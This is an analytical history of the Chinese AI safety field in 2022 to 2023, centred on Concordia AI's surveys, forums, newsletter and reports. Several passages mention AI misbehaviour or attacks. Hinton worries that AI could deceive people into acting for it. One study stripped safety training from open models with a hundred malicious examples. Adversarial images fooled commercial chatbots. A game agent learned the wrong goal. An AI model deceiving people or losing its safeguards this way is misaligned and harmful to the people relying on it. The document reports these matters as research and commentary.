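By October 2023 Concordia's staff were helping to write the safety literature as well as translating and teaching it. At the end of that month a team led by several senior Chinese researchers released *AI Alignment* (2023), a long English-language survey of the field. The team included Gao, who directed Peng Cheng Laboratory, a state-backed institute in Shenzhen; Guo Yike, the provost of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology; Zhu Song-Chun, the dean of the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence; and Yang Yaodong, who ran an alignment laboratory at Peking University. Tse, Duan Yawen and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia were also on the team. Concordia's newsletter said that the senior researchers led the work and that its own three staff "participated as co-authors". There is no reason to doubt this modest description.

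The survey starts from four objectives, abbreviated RICE. A system should be robust, meaning that it keeps behaving well in unfamiliar or hostile conditions; interpretable, so that people can work out how it reaches its decisions; controllable, so that people can direct and stop it; and ethical. The survey divides methods for reaching these objectives into forward alignment, which trains a system to behave as intended, and backward alignment, which checks whether the training worked and governs the system accordingly.

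Forward alignment has two parts. One is learning from feedback, of which RLHF is the best-known example. Its weakness is that people may reward an answer that merely looks right, and the problem gets worse once a model can do work that its judges can't follow. The other is learning under distribution shift, which means training a system to keep behaving well when conditions differ from those in training. In one well-known experiment, in which Krueger took part, researchers trained a program to play a video game where the reward, a coin, always lay at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the program often ran past it to the right-hand end. It could still play the game skilfully, but it had learned to go right rather than to get the coin.

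Backward alignment also has two parts. Assurance means gathering evidence about a trained system, for example by testing it for dangerous behaviour, having people attack it on purpose, or examining its internal workings. Governance covers the rules that companies, governments and outside auditors apply to it. The paper calls the combination of all four parts the alignment cycle. Developers train a system, test it and decide how people may use it, then turn what they learn into requirements for the next round of training. In the game, assurance would mean moving the coin to test the program before release, and forward alignment would then mean retraining it with coins in many places.

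The scheme makes governance part of alignment, where many writers would restrict the word to training and perhaps testing. This suits an organisation like Concordia, which works on both policy and technical safety, though nothing suggests that the three Concordia authors were responsible for the choice. One argument for including governance is that if training methods are unreliable, someone has to decide what happens when a system fails its tests, and better feedback will not settle that. The drawback is that "alignment" becomes a very broad term. The authors knew this, and described their broad definition as "an explicit choice".

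The survey's definition of alignment is much broader than the one Concordia's analyst had used in February 2022. The analyst had said that many Chinese safety researchers worked on robustness and interpretability "instead of more alignment-relevant topics like goal specification", which is the problem of telling a machine what one actually wants. In the survey, robustness and interpretability are two of the four main objectives of alignment, so a Chinese professor who had spent years making image classifiers harder to fool was working on a main part of the subject rather than at its edge.

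Other researchers in China were also summarising this literature. On September 26, about a month earlier, a team under Xiong Deyi at Tianjin University had released a survey of alignment for large language models. It divided the field differently, using a distinction already common in Western work between outer alignment (giving a system the right objective) and inner alignment (making sure the system really adopts it). It also covered scalable oversight (ways for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves) and mechanistic interpretability (trying to reverse-engineer a model's internal calculations). On the same day that the larger alignment survey came out, Xiong's group released a survey of evaluations, including tests for power-seeking and self-awareness. Concordia reported both Tianjin papers in its newsletter and did not mention any involvement in them.

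### What the teaching changed

Concordia counted at least thirteen notable Chinese laboratories that had released safety preprints in the year to October 2023, according to the executive summary reproduced in the forum post *New report on the state of AI safety in China*. That looks like quick progress since the analyst's talk in February 2022. Concordia taught alignment during part of that period, which may have contributed.

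But OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, so almost all of that year's preprints came after it. ChatGPT gave Chinese companies a product to match and Chinese scientists a reason to think about more capable systems. In her interview with Carnegie Council, Ng said the surge in debate came after its launch. Tse said in the same interview that China had more than 200 large models by early 2024. All of them needed some training to give useful and acceptable answers, and RLHF was the obvious method. A laboratory that improved RLHF was doing alignment research by almost anyone's definition, whether or not its staff had ever worried about losing control of AI.

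The content of the new research fits this explanation. Concordia found that the laboratories' work on specifying goals mostly used variants of RLHF. Their published tests of their own models mainly covered truthfulness and toxic content rather than more dangerous abilities. A company needs to check both before it shows a chatbot to the Chinese public and regulators. If teaching about advanced AI had driven the change, one would expect more early work on problems specific to advanced AI, such as deception or loss of control.

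In September 2023, researchers at Fudan University surveyed programs that use language models to act on their own, and warned that very capable ones might try to "seize control of the world". Much of the strongest work, though, was still on robustness, where Chinese researchers had long been active. Zhu Jun's team at Tsinghua altered images to fool models whose inner workings it could see, then tried the same images on commercial chatbots. The images fooled Google's Bard 22 percent of the time, Microsoft's Bing Chat 26 percent, OpenAI's GPT-4V 45 percent and Baidu's ERNIE Bot 86 percent. Researchers from Shanghai AI Laboratory, Fudan and the University of California, Santa Barbara, removed the safety training from several open models with a hundred malicious examples and one hour on a single graphics processor. They could do this because Meta and others had released models that anyone could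 download and alter, another change in those two years that Concordia had nothing to do with.

Outside accounts don't give Concordia's teaching a large role either. Singer and colleagues trace Chinese concern about advanced AI to a small group of scientists in the late 2010s. Jeffrey Ding told Sixth Tone that the momentum came from policy and from laboratories and researchers, especially at Peking University and Tsinghua. Both explanations leave room for help from Concordia but don't depend on it.

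It is also unclear how many researchers needed translations. jskatt's case for translation assumed that most people in China couldn't read the material in English, which is true of the population but not of machine-learning researchers, who have to read and publish in English. Tse told Carnegie Council that Chinese safety and governance experts followed OpenAI's work "on a daily basis". Ding has said that people quickly translate Western coverage of AI for Chinese readers, but not the reverse, and 80,000 Hours cites this as a reason to translate from Chinese into English. Translation into Chinese probably mattered more for undergraduates, officials and journalists. It could also supply the agreed vocabulary researchers need to discuss alignment with a ministry. Counts of preprints would measure very little of these effects.

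Concordia's later figures are more careful, but they can't settle the matter. For their 2024 report, Zhou, Ng and Tse collected Chinese papers on the safety of frontier models from April 2023 onwards. They found an average of six a month for the first seven months and nearly fifteen a month for the next six. The collection begins four months after ChatGPT's release, so it contains no earlier period for comparison. Alignment was the most popular topic and few papers covered interpretability, almost the reverse of the analyst's description in 2022. But Zhou, Ng and Tse had excluded work on smaller models, and they noted that much Chinese interpretability research was on those models.

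The number of leading groups fell from thirteen to eleven in the same report, because a group now needed a senior researcher with at least three frontier safety papers. Five of the original groups dropped out, two at Tsinghua became one, and four new ones came in. The report looked for senior researchers among the last two or three names on each paper, where the people who direct the work usually appear. Eight of the eleven groups had a leading safety researcher with a best-paper award or nomination at a major conference, or a place among the most cited 2 percent of scientists in their field. These were established scientists who had turned part of a laboratory towards a new subject, and probably not many of them did so because of a lecture series.

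For the same reason, the figures would miss most of what Concordia's teaching could have achieved. A student who heard Christiano in 2022 and began a doctorate on alignment the next year would be a first or middle author in 2024, and the method doesn't count those positions. Any effect of the lectures and the fellowship would appear in the careers of such students several years later. Measuring it would require a record of who attended and, ideally, a comparison with similar students who didn't.

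The alignment survey is the clearest direct connection between Concordia and one of the leading groups. Yang's laboratory at Peking University was on the 2024 list, and three of Concordia's staff wrote the survey with him and his colleagues, so they were working together by the autumn of 2023. This doesn't show that Concordia interested any of the researchers in the subject. Gao's interest came first, since he was writing about the dangers of AGI in 2021.

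## Forums and advice inside China

On June 10, 2023, the second day of BAAI's annual conference in Beijing, Chinese and Western researchers spoke at a full-day forum on AI safety and alignment. Concordia AI says it "co-hosted and moderated" the forum, which was its most prominent event inside China before the Bletchley summit. The speakers came from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, and from Tsinghua, Peking University and BAAI.

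The programme published the day before in LongPort's *2023 Beijing Intelligence Conference* (2023) independently confirms part of this. It lists Tse, under his Chinese name and as the founder of 安远AI, among the leading figures due to take part, along with BAAI's chairman, Zhang Hongjiang, and Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic. It doesn't describe Concordia as a co-host, and press reports of the day credit BAAI alone. Both are consistent with Concordia having co-hosted a session, because big conferences often share sessions with partners that reporters have no reason to mention. But they don't show how the two organisations divided the work, including who chose the topics and who paid.

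LongPort's English version of the forum's title, AI安全与对齐, is "AI Security and Alignment", which translates *anquan* (安全) as "security". The programme included the release of a Chinese book called "Man-Machine Alignment", almost certainly *The Alignment Problem* by Brian Christian, who was also due to attend.

### What the speakers argued

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, opened the forum by video. Global Times' *OpenAI CEO calls for global cooperation on AI regulation* (2023) reports his prediction that within a decade AGI systems might surpass human expertise "in nearly every domain". He was fairly confident that developers would solve the problems of existing AI. More powerful systems, he thought, would need international cooperation, and he had two proposals, according to Synced's *Forefront Dialogues With AI Luminaries Sam Altman, Yann LeCun, and Geoffrey Hinton* (2023). Countries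 should agree on common norms and standards through an inclusive process, and they should find verifiable ways to build trust that others were developing AI safely. (Synced has him calling for "API governance" and "API safety", where he must have said AGI or AI.)

Altman suggested starting with scientists, who could share what they learned about safety without giving away commercial secrets. He also recommended technical work on scalable oversight, in which AI systems help people supervise other AI systems. He cited the International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, as a precedent for cooperation between governments. Nuclear inspectors can measure uranium, but what an AI inspector would measure is much less clear. Tse had run into the same difficulty in his 2019 talk. Altman said he had "no illusions that this will be easy", but he didn't offer a method.

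Altman also had a credibility problem. Sarah Zheng's Bloomberg article *OpenAI's CEO Sam Altman calls on China to help shape AI safety* reports that he had clashed with European regulators at the end of May, after saying that OpenAI might leave the European Union if it passed a proposed law on AI.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning who had recently left Google, gave the closing talk, "Two Paths to Intelligence". One path is the ordinary digital computer, which keeps software separate from hardware, so a trained model can run on many machines and outlast any of them. In the other, which Hinton called mortal computation, a network learns to use the physical quirks of one particular piece of analogue hardware, even if nobody knows exactly what they are. Its knowledge would be lost when the hardware failed. Hinton had been studying this approach as a way to run large language models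 with much less energy, and his research led him to conclude that artificial neural networks might soon surpass biological ones.

He worried most about deception. A system that was very good at deceiving people would not need a body to do harm, because it could get people to act for it. He gave the example of people who attacked a building in Washington believing they were saving democracy. He thought humanity had one small advantage, because these systems had not evolved and so might lack the aggressive goals of hominids. But he knew of no case in which a less intelligent thing controlled a much more intelligent one.

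Wallstreetcn's *"Turing Award winner" Yao Qizhi talks with Stuart Russell* (2023) covers a dialogue between Russell and Andrew Yao. Russell was less impressed by current models than Hinton was. He said that ChatGPT and GPT-4 did not understand the world and that language models were just one piece of the AGI puzzle. He complained that nobody could explain how they worked. An aircraft engineer can show how a plane's shape and engines keep it in the air, but AI developers cannot connect what a language model does with what happens inside it. Companies were nevertheless competing without apparent constraint, and had said that they would keep building more powerful systems regardless of the risks. Russell warned that people might lose control of their future, as gorillas had lost control of theirs to people.

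Yao wanted countries to agree on how to govern AI before anyone built AGI or an arms race began. But he thought people had to solve their own problems first. He said that a machine, or "more accurately, the owners of machines", might want to change people's behaviour and hide that intention inside a complex program. Concordia's one-sentence summary of the dialogue mentions the arms race and the need for AI decisions to reflect everyone's interests, but not the owners. It should have included them, because better alignment, in the narrow sense of making a machine do what its owner wants, would make this problem worse.

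Huang Tiejun spoke about the difficulty of controlling an entity more intelligent than people. According to Concordia's summary, he argued that nobody could close the discussion because so little was known about building safe AI. His 2021 article with Gao Wen and others had already divided the risks of AGI into models that people can't interpret, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and the "uncontrollability of consciousness". Logogram finds that these categories roughly match earlier Western ones, but that much of the article is confused. Huang and his co-authors recommend evolutionary algorithms as a feasible way to give AGI human values, then call that extremely difficult in the next paragraph.

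At the same conference Huang announced that BAAI was making its Wu Dao 3.0 models fully open source. They included language models with 7 billion and 33 billion parameters, and the licence allowed commercial use. Huang presented this as a way to stop any one company from monopolising the technology. He evidently didn't think the models were dangerous enough to hold back, and by the standards of the day they probably weren't. Altman also told the Beijing audience that OpenAI planned to open-source more models as part of its safety efforts.

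Not everyone at the conference was alarmed. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, said that current systems made "very stupid mistakes" and were nowhere near human-level intelligence. He expected people to be able to control future systems by giving them suitable objectives, so that the systems would not try to dominate the world. This assumes that developers can specify the right objectives, and Russell has argued for years that they can't be trusted to do so.

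### How the media covered it

Altman got most of the attention. Zheng's article for Bloomberg began with Altman's call for China to play a key role in shaping safety rules, and placed it in the context of the technological rivalry between China and the United States. Some of the coverage in China drew on this American news agency's account. Caixin's *OpenAI's CEO Calls on China to Help Shape AI Safety Guidelines* (2023) carried the Bloomberg story the same day. Two days later, Li's *OpenAI CEO*, in the Chinese trade outlet JW Insights, repeated much of it and credited Bloomberg.

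Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, sent a reporter and quoted Altman at length on China's AI talent and on great powers cooperating in difficult times. It also quoted Wang Peng of the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences, who blamed people in the United States for "hyping China threat" and making international rules harder to agree on. Altman had not said who was to blame for the tensions between the two countries. In the foreign trade press, ETCentric's *Altman Calls on China to Participate in Global AI Rulemaking* noted that about a dozen prominent Americans and Britons had taken part despite those tensions. Wallstreetcn put Yao's warning about unfair machines in its headline, so at least one Chinese outlet considered a Chinese speaker's argument newsworthy in its own right.

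Neither Zheng nor Global Times mentions Concordia. The forum may have made the organisation better known to attendees, but it did little to make it known to newspaper readers.

### What each side gained

A small social enterprise could hardly have attracted the audience that BAAI did, or made the subject look so respectable, by itself. Zheng notes that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had named BAAI one of three frontrunners in AI innovation. Synced describes a packed auditorium for Altman, and LongPort announced live streams of the forum on an app and on Weibo and WeChat, two of China's largest social platforms.

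What Concordia supplied in return can only be inferred. It knew the alignment literature and many of the people who wrote it. Christian and Max Tegmark, both listed as speakers or guests at the conference, had lectured for Concordia the year before, and Tse had consulted for OpenAI. BAAI had less expertise of its own, going by Logogram's judgment that it has not been a major producer of safety research. Concordia could have suggested speakers, told them what a Chinese audience would want to hear, and asked informed questions as moderator.

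But Concordia's newsletter does not say who invited Altman or anyone else, and BAAI had plenty of foreign contacts. It had hosted Russell in 2021, and its 2023 conference attracted four Turing Award winners. Two days before the forum, Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research had also hosted Tegmark and David Krueger, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Max Tegmark & Professor David Krueger Discuss the Impact and Risks* (2023). Krueger was another of Concordia's 2022 lecturers, so Concordia may have helped arrange that event, or Tsinghua may have managed without it. BAAI could probably have booked Altman and Hinton without help. Concordia probably contributed more to filling the rest of the day with people who worked on alignment, which was a more specialised job.

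Other hosts later made similar arrangements with Concordia AI. On December 9, 2023, it chaired a session on frontier AI safety at a forum organised by Tsinghua and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, with guests from Anthropic and xAI.

### The Boao session

The Boao Forum for Asia, a China-based organisation best known for its annual meeting of politicians and business leaders, also runs a Global Economic Development and Security Forum. On October 29, 2023, three days before the Bletchley summit opened, Tse moderated a session at that forum on AI-generated content, with the legal scholar Ji Weidong of Shanghai Jiao Tong University presiding. Concordia AI reports that the organisers had invited Tse to moderate, and that it released a Chinese-language report on the risks, safety and governance of frontier large models at the event.

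Chinese regulators were already familiar with AI-generated content and had written rules on deepfakes and chatbots, but they were not familiar with frontier risk. Sharing a report on these much larger dangers at an event about AI-generated content was a sensible way to reach people who might come to hear about fake videos but would not attend a day on alignment.

Concordia's newsletter announced the report by its title, without setting out its argument or recommendations. *AI Safety in China #5*, which Concordia published in late November, shows more clearly which policies it favoured that autumn. It suggested that the Chinese and American governments could use their new talks to discuss which standards to set internationally and which to leave to each country, share lessons from regulating AI at home, and discuss how to raise the share of government and industry funding that went to safety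 and governance rather than to making AI more capable. Concordia had already called a fixed minimum share "a powerful proposal" when Chinese and Western scientists recommended one in October. These are moderate ideas that leave each government free to write its own rules.

### Advice to companies and the industry alliance

Concordia also advised companies in China and Singapore for a fee, but it has not described what they asked. In their 2024 report, Zhou, Ng and Tse use the word "advises" broadly, to cover hosting forums and organising lectures as well as giving policy advice. One publication from this side of the organisation is a co-written report on the responsible open-sourcing of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which developers build other products. Companies like Alibaba and laboratories like BAAI have to decide when to release such models openly, so the report's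 subject may indicate what clients wanted to know, though this is a guess.

According to the same report, the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance had selected Concordia for a more official position, deputy chief expert of its safety governance committee. The alliance announced the committee on September 27, 2023, and tasked it with passing industry's views to policymakers, supporting platforms for AI safety/security, and learning from those who supervise safety in other industries. Four central government departments oversee the alliance, including the Cyberspace Administration of China, which wrote the country's rules on generative AI.

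These sources don't give a date for the appointment, but it must have happened between September 27, 2023, and May 14, 2024, when the report came out. It probably came after the Bletchley summit. The early November issue of Concordia's newsletter described the new committee and had a section on Concordia's own recent work, but neither it nor the late November issue mentioned a post on the committee. The appointment may have come soon after the summit, since the 2024 report refers readers to Concordia's review of 2023 for details of the work it lists.

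The title of deputy chief expert probably overstates the role. The head of the committee's governance group is a senior executive at the government think tank that leads the alliance, according to AI Standards Hub's *Naying Hu*. Large companies also have places among the experts. Bao Chenfu, who chairs Baidu's security technology committee, is a vice-chair of the committee's expert group, according to *专家会员*, a Chinese list of industry specialists. A deputy chief expert could have valuable, regular conversations with such people but would have had to persuade them.

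By May 2024 the committee had published a safety benchmark that mostly tested content security and data security. The benchmark also tested two aspects of what the committee called AI "consciousness", namely whether a model appealed for rights and whether it showed "anti-humanity tendencies". The test for anti-humanity tendencies is at least loosely related to the worries about loss of control at the BAAI forum. Zhou, Ng and Tse describe the benchmark without saying that Concordia had any part in it.

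### Evidence of influence

Showing convincingly that Concordia influenced a rule would require a draft, a later version that differed from it, and some reason to connect the change with Concordia's advice. The rules on generative AI come closest to meeting these conditions. The Cyberspace Administration published a draft in April 2023 and the final version on July 13, about five weeks after the BAAI forum.

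The changes instead loosened the rules. The regulator dropped a demand that training data and generated content be true and accurate. It also dropped a three-month deadline for retraining a model after reports that it had produced banned content, exempted research that was not open to the public, and added more language supporting AI development. Concordia concluded that the final rules did not address extreme risks such as loss of control. Five weeks is very little time to affect a regulation, so the outcome is not evidence of Concordia's longer-term influence or lack of it. It does suggest that the regulator was more receptive that summer to arguments for AI development. Two years later, Singer and colleagues wrote that Chinese leaders had signalled concern about safety but put innovation and economic growth first.

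In October the Ministry of Science and Technology and nine other departments finalized a system of ethics reviews that required independent experts to examine some AI projects before development began. These included highly autonomous decision-making systems that posed risks to safety or health, a category that could cover a dangerous frontier model but would apply equally to a self-driving car. Under the draft security standard of the same month, testers would check 4,000 items of training data by hand for matters such as political content, discrimination and privacy, and at least 96 percent would have to pass.

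Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative, also from October, called on developers to "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The science ministry's expert committee had used nearly the same words in 2021, so the phrase need not reflect the influence of the BAAI forum, where similar concerns came up, or of anyone else in 2023. Concordia's survey that month, summarised in *New report on the state of AI safety in China*, found that domestic standards on AI safety still dealt mostly with security and robustness. One exception was a 2023 document in which China's top AI standards body referred to alignment.

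In August 2023, scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published an unofficial draft of a national AI law that dealt more directly with loss of control. The draft would require companies to get a permit for the riskiest kinds of AI and to employ people who knew how to supervise it and keep it controllable. Concordia led the English translation for DigiChina after the draft was written, which doesn't suggest that it shaped the text.

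There is even less evidence about companies. Baidu's Robin Li warned about losing control of advanced AI on May 26, two weeks before the BAAI forum, and Concordia believed he was the first head of a major Chinese technology company to do so in public. Alibaba and Tencent published substantial reports on frontier safety in December 2023 and January 2024. Zhou, Ng and Tse knew of no earlier major report on the subject from a Chinese laboratory, and they called companies' internal ethics and governance practices "largely a black box". No client is publicly known to have changed its policy on Concordia's advice before the summit.

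Industry seemed to be taking up the subject. The industry alliance announced its "Deep Alignment" project in October, and on November 19 the Shanghai AI Industry Association held a forum on "Large Model Safety and Alignment" under the guidance of a district government official. About 30 companies, laboratories and universities attended the forum, which had a very similar title to the June forum at BAAI. Concordia reported both as news and did not claim a part in either.

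That silence is some evidence against influence, because an organisation that depends on being useful has good reason to mention its successes. But consultants also keep their clients' business confidential, and an adviser who boasted in an English newsletter of having changed a Chinese regulation might not be asked again, so Concordia may have had influence in private. The public record before November 2023 shows that Concordia could bring together scientists, executives and some people close to government, but it does not connect its advice with a change in any rule or company policy.

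## Reporting Chinese views to readers abroad

Concordia's advice to companies and officials left few public traces, but anyone can check its writing in English. In 2022 its staff mostly brought foreign ideas into China through lectures and translations. In 2023 they also began explaining Chinese views to readers abroad. By late October they had produced a website of translated Chinese writing, a newsletter, the English version of a draft AI law, and a report of about 160 pages called *State of AI Safety in China*.

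In the report's summary, Concordia explained that it wrote the report because China's actions on AI had effects worldwide, but international understanding of Chinese thinking on safety "remains limited". The report was timely because the British government was about to hold a summit on frontier AI. Policy advisers in London might need to know who Zeng Yi was, and few of them could read him in Chinese. Logogram later found that people who didn't know Chinese still sometimes assumed that China had no discussion of AI risk.

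Concordia also had an interest in finding that Chinese experts shared Western fears about AI. One of its stated purposes was to promote international cooperation on AI safety, which looks more promising if they do.

### The website and the newsletter

The website, Chinese Perspectives on AI, is the simplest of the four. Concordia used it to publish translations of writings on AI risk by Zeng and other prominent Chinese thinkers, and promised to add more from time to time. Full translations let readers follow an expert's argument as well as see the alarming line that a journalist would quote.

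The newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, began in the late summer of 2023 and was to come out about every two weeks. Concordia AI announced that the newsletter would cover China's part in reducing AI risks, "particularly extreme risks from frontier AI models", under three headings: international positions, domestic rules and technical research. Most of the longer items start with a paragraph of background on the people and institutions, summarise the speech, rule or paper in one or more paragraphs, and then give Concordia's own view in a paragraph headed "Implications".

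The first issue, for example, led with the United Nations Security Council's first formal meeting on AI, held in July 2023, which two Chinese speakers addressed. The background paragraph identifies Zhang Jun as China's ambassador and Zeng as one of seven members of the science ministry's expert committee on AI governance. It also notes that Zeng had signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on the risk of extinction from AI, which helps readers see why he was a relevant choice.

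Concordia's summary of Zhang's speech begins with the parts closest to its own concerns. He called safety "the bottom line that must be upheld", asked for better testing and warning systems, worried about terrorists using AI, and wanted people to be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". But the summary also includes his attack on a "certain developed country" for seeking "technological hegemony", which it explains is a common Chinese government criticism of the United States. He also spoke about the gap between rich and poor countries. Concordia linked to the speech in both English and Chinese, so readers could see what the summary had left out.

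Zeng went much further, telling the council that AI carried a risk of human extinction, that nobody had given a superintelligence any practical reason to protect people, and that finding such a reason might take decades. He also doubted that current generative AI was intelligent. He wanted people to keep the final decision on using nuclear weapons.

Concordia moved from reporting to interpretation in its "Implications" paragraph. It wrote that Zhang's references to human control suggested "Chinese government awareness and concern about extreme AI risks". Awareness is a fair reading, but concern about extreme risks is a further inference, because a stop button is equally useful on a weapon, a power grid or a trading system, and Zhang, as Concordia summarised him, never mentioned superintelligence or extinction. Zeng did, but he wasn't speaking for the government. Concordia stated in its headline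 that the two men spoke separately, but a hurried reader who saw the speeches side by side could easily have attributed some of Zeng's alarm to Zhang. Concordia ended the paragraph more carefully, saying that the willingness of "the Chinese (or any) government" to act on such risks remained to be seen.

An item on Robin Li of Baidu raises a similar doubt. Concordia thought that his warning about losing control of advanced AI could signal openness to talks with foreign developers. Li had spent most of his speech on the benefits of large models. The newsletter also printed his remark that one must first reach the card table to get a say in the rules and a ticket to the global competition. That remark supports a less friendly reading, that Baidu wanted to build bigger models quickly to get a say in the rules, but the newsletter doesn't mention this.

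The technical items in the same issue are more restrained. Concordia reported that a team from Alibaba and Beijing Jiaotong University had tested ChatGPT and nine Chinese models on how often they gave harmful answers, and that ChatGPT did best. It called a Peking University laboratory's explicit focus on alignment "an encouraging sign" of growing interest among Chinese scientists, but said it was unclear how promising the laboratory's "safe RLHF" method was.

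### One draft law and several readings

Scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences wrote the draft AI law and published it in August 2023. Kwan Yee Ng and Jason Zhou of Concordia edited the English version for DigiChina, a Stanford University project, with contributions from three outside specialists. According to an editor's note to DigiChina's *Translation* (2023), DigiChina had not checked the English version for accuracy, so its reliability depends on Concordia and the three specialists.

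The draft's main device is a "negative list" of risky AI products and services. A company would need a permit before it could begin research on anything on the list. To get one, it would have to put a Chinese citizen in charge, employ specialists in human supervision, and submit a security assessment. The regulator would normally have 45 days to decide. Products and services not on the list would need only a filing. The draft also has a chapter on promoting AI through public computing power, shared data and money for the industry. Another article forbids content that subverts state power or damages the national image.

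DigiChina then asked five people to comment, and its *Forum* is a rare chance to compare Concordia's reading of a Chinese text with other people's. Zhou acknowledged that socialist values, privacy and discrimination were major concerns in the draft, but devoted much of his comment to frontier AI. He took the extra oversight of foundation models and the articles on human control as evidence of "a degree of convergence between expert Chinese and international views".

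Among the others, Mingli Shi asked whether a new National AI Office could avoid the turf wars that had fragmented the enforcement of China's privacy law. Hunter Dorwart, a lawyer, looked at how companies would reconcile the draft with their existing data obligations. Qiheng Chen liked how the draft divided responsibility between model developers and the firms that sell products based on their models, but thought it was too hard on open-source developers. Johanna Costigan, a writer, came close to contradicting Zhou. She admired the draft because it dealt with present problems, unlike the Western open letters, which she said treated AI like "a faraway meteor heading to earth".

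The text offers some support for both Zhou and Costigan, and Concordia's reading of it was defensible, if somewhat generous. One article would require that people be able to supervise and control AI continuously. But under the article on drawing up the negative list, the regulator would have to consider how important an AI product is to the economy and society, and how much harm would follow if someone attacked, tampered with, destroyed or illegally obtained it. Those are dangers from intruders, or "security" in the English sense. The article doesn't mention a system that escapes its operators' control. Zhou reasonably called the draft vague about how the list would be drawn up, but neither he nor the newsletter mentioned the article's criteria. The newsletter also classed a demand for "safe and controllable" technical measures as a concern about loss of control, although Chinese leaders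 have often used such phrases to mean national control over a technology.

Much the same thing happened with a rival draft in 2024, Zhang and Yang's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*. Georgetown University's translators introduced it as covering liability for misuse, copyright in training data and intellectual property. In their 2024 report, Zhou, Ng and Tse discussed the two drafts together and highlighted oversight of large foundation models and a provision on value alignment for AGI. They also said that both drafts were mainly about promoting development.

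It was unclear from the start how much either draft mattered. Concordia noted that the academy was prestigious but not generally thought to be a key influence on AI policy. DigiChina recalled that scholars had written a draft on privacy in 2005, but that the government set it aside for years and little of it survived in the law that took effect in 2021. In October 2026 Concordia AI was still reporting on expert drafts of an AI law.

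### The October 2023 report

*State of AI Safety in China*, published on October 23, 2023, covers domestic regulation, China's international positions, technical research, expert opinion, company practice and public opinion. Concordia believed it was the first attempt at a comprehensive survey of the subject, and delayed an issue of the newsletter to finish it.

The subject throughout is frontier risk, which Zhou, Ng and Tse defined more exactly in the next edition with a diagram plotting generality against potential harm. They included highly capable general models, such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, and narrow systems in dangerous fields such as bioengineering. They left out autonomous weapons, older general models like GPT-3, and narrow systems they considered low-risk, such as DeepMind's AlphaGo and its protein-structure program AlphaFold. These limits are sensible for a report on frontier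 safety, but most of what the Chinese government did about AI in 2023 concerned censorship, privacy and fraud. In a report with this scope, such rules matter mainly because they might later be used to address frontier risks.

Concordia worked largely from public material: regulations, standards, speeches, research papers, company statements and existing opinion polls. Public documents are good evidence of what a regulator requires but weaker evidence of what happens inside a company, and Concordia was careful to write about the tests that laboratories "have publicly stated they conducted".

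Concordia found that China had powerful regulatory tools but was not using them against frontier risks. Companies had to register certain algorithms with the government and pass safety/security reviews before offering some services, and a new system of ethics reviews could also cover research. Concordia argued that the government could later use these tools against frontier risks. Regulators can use a registry to find out which systems exist and whom to contact about them. But China had not shown that it had the other things regulators would need to stop a dangerous model, which are tests for dangerous abilities and a willingness to refuse approval based on the results.

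Later events support this argument, but only slowly. In February 2024 a standards committee finalised the generative AI standard it had drafted the previous October. According to Zhou, Ng and Tse, the final version mentioned deception, self-replication and help with biological weapons as "long-term" risks, but contained no concrete measures against them. By September 2026, about three years after the draft, China's AI regulator was flagging loss of control and the combination of AI and biology, according to a headline in Concordia AI's newsletter.

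The report's finding on diplomacy was more immediately useful to foreign readers. China had stepped up its efforts to promote international cooperation on AI. Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative, announced five days before the report came out, supported human control and action against misuse by extremists. But the Chinese government clearly preferred to discuss AI under the United Nations. Concordia concluded that cooperation depended on choosing the right forum. This advice did not quite fit the British summit nine days later, which was held outside the UN.

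Concordia judged that Chinese technical research had improved quickly and that its work on robustness was notable by international standards. Researchers had also done a lot of work on interpretability, though more for computer vision than for language models. The serious gap was in evaluation. Some researchers had built safety tests for Chinese language models, but these did not cover dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a pathogen or break into a computer network. A model might have these capabilities and still pass every test for truthfulness and polite language.

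Concordia wrote that Chinese laboratories had "largely adopted a passive approach" to governing frontier risks themselves. Many had published ethical principles since 2018, but these were general and did not address the safety of frontier models. When Concordia returned to the subject in early November, it contrasted the Chinese laboratories with American companies, some of which had made commitments on attacking their own models to find weaknesses, rewarding outsiders who found flaws, and watermarking.

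The expert chapter is the most upbeat, because frontier risk had become a common topic of debate that year. It also mentions "bottom-line thinking", a Chinese idea that resembles the precautionary principle in European policy.

Concordia had very little to report on public opinion. Existing surveys were old, had few participants and often asked imprecise questions. Concordia said the surveys "weakly" suggested that people thought the benefits of AI outweighed the harms. In one survey, both members of the public and AI scholars believed that AGI posed existential risks but still wanted it to be developed. Concordia inferred that they thought the risks were controllable. That may be right, but respondents could also have thought the benefits were worth the risk, or expected another country to build AGI anyway.

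The problem remained the following spring. Zhou, Ng and Tse found only one new relevant poll, by the state-backed outlet The Paper, in which 63 percent agreed that further development of AI might lead to loss of control. More than two-thirds of respondents were under 35, and it was unclear what "loss of control" meant in the poll. The authors put an asterisk beside their conclusions about the public and told readers to treat them with caution.

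An organisation that only wanted to make China look good would have left out much of this criticism. The criticism also suited Concordia's purposes in one respect, because a safety adviser can be useful in a country with capable scientists, unused rules and passive companies. The report's summary often follows a bad finding with a hopeful one. For example, Concordia took the main standards body's mention of alignment as "suggesting growing attention towards frontier capabilities", though one reference in one document is weak evidence of a trend.

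### Whom to translate

A website of Chinese writing on AI risk naturally leaves out people who don't write about the subject. That is reasonable for such a site, but it can mislead foreign readers who take the collection as a representative sample of Chinese opinion. They could not tell from the site whether Zeng's views were shared by most Chinese AI scientists or by a tenth of them.

Readers abroad got two accurate but very different pictures of Huang Tiejun of BAAI, depending on what writers chose to report. Hannas and his colleagues presented him as an advocate of superintelligence. A year later, the first newsletter presented him as a worried speaker at the BAAI forum.

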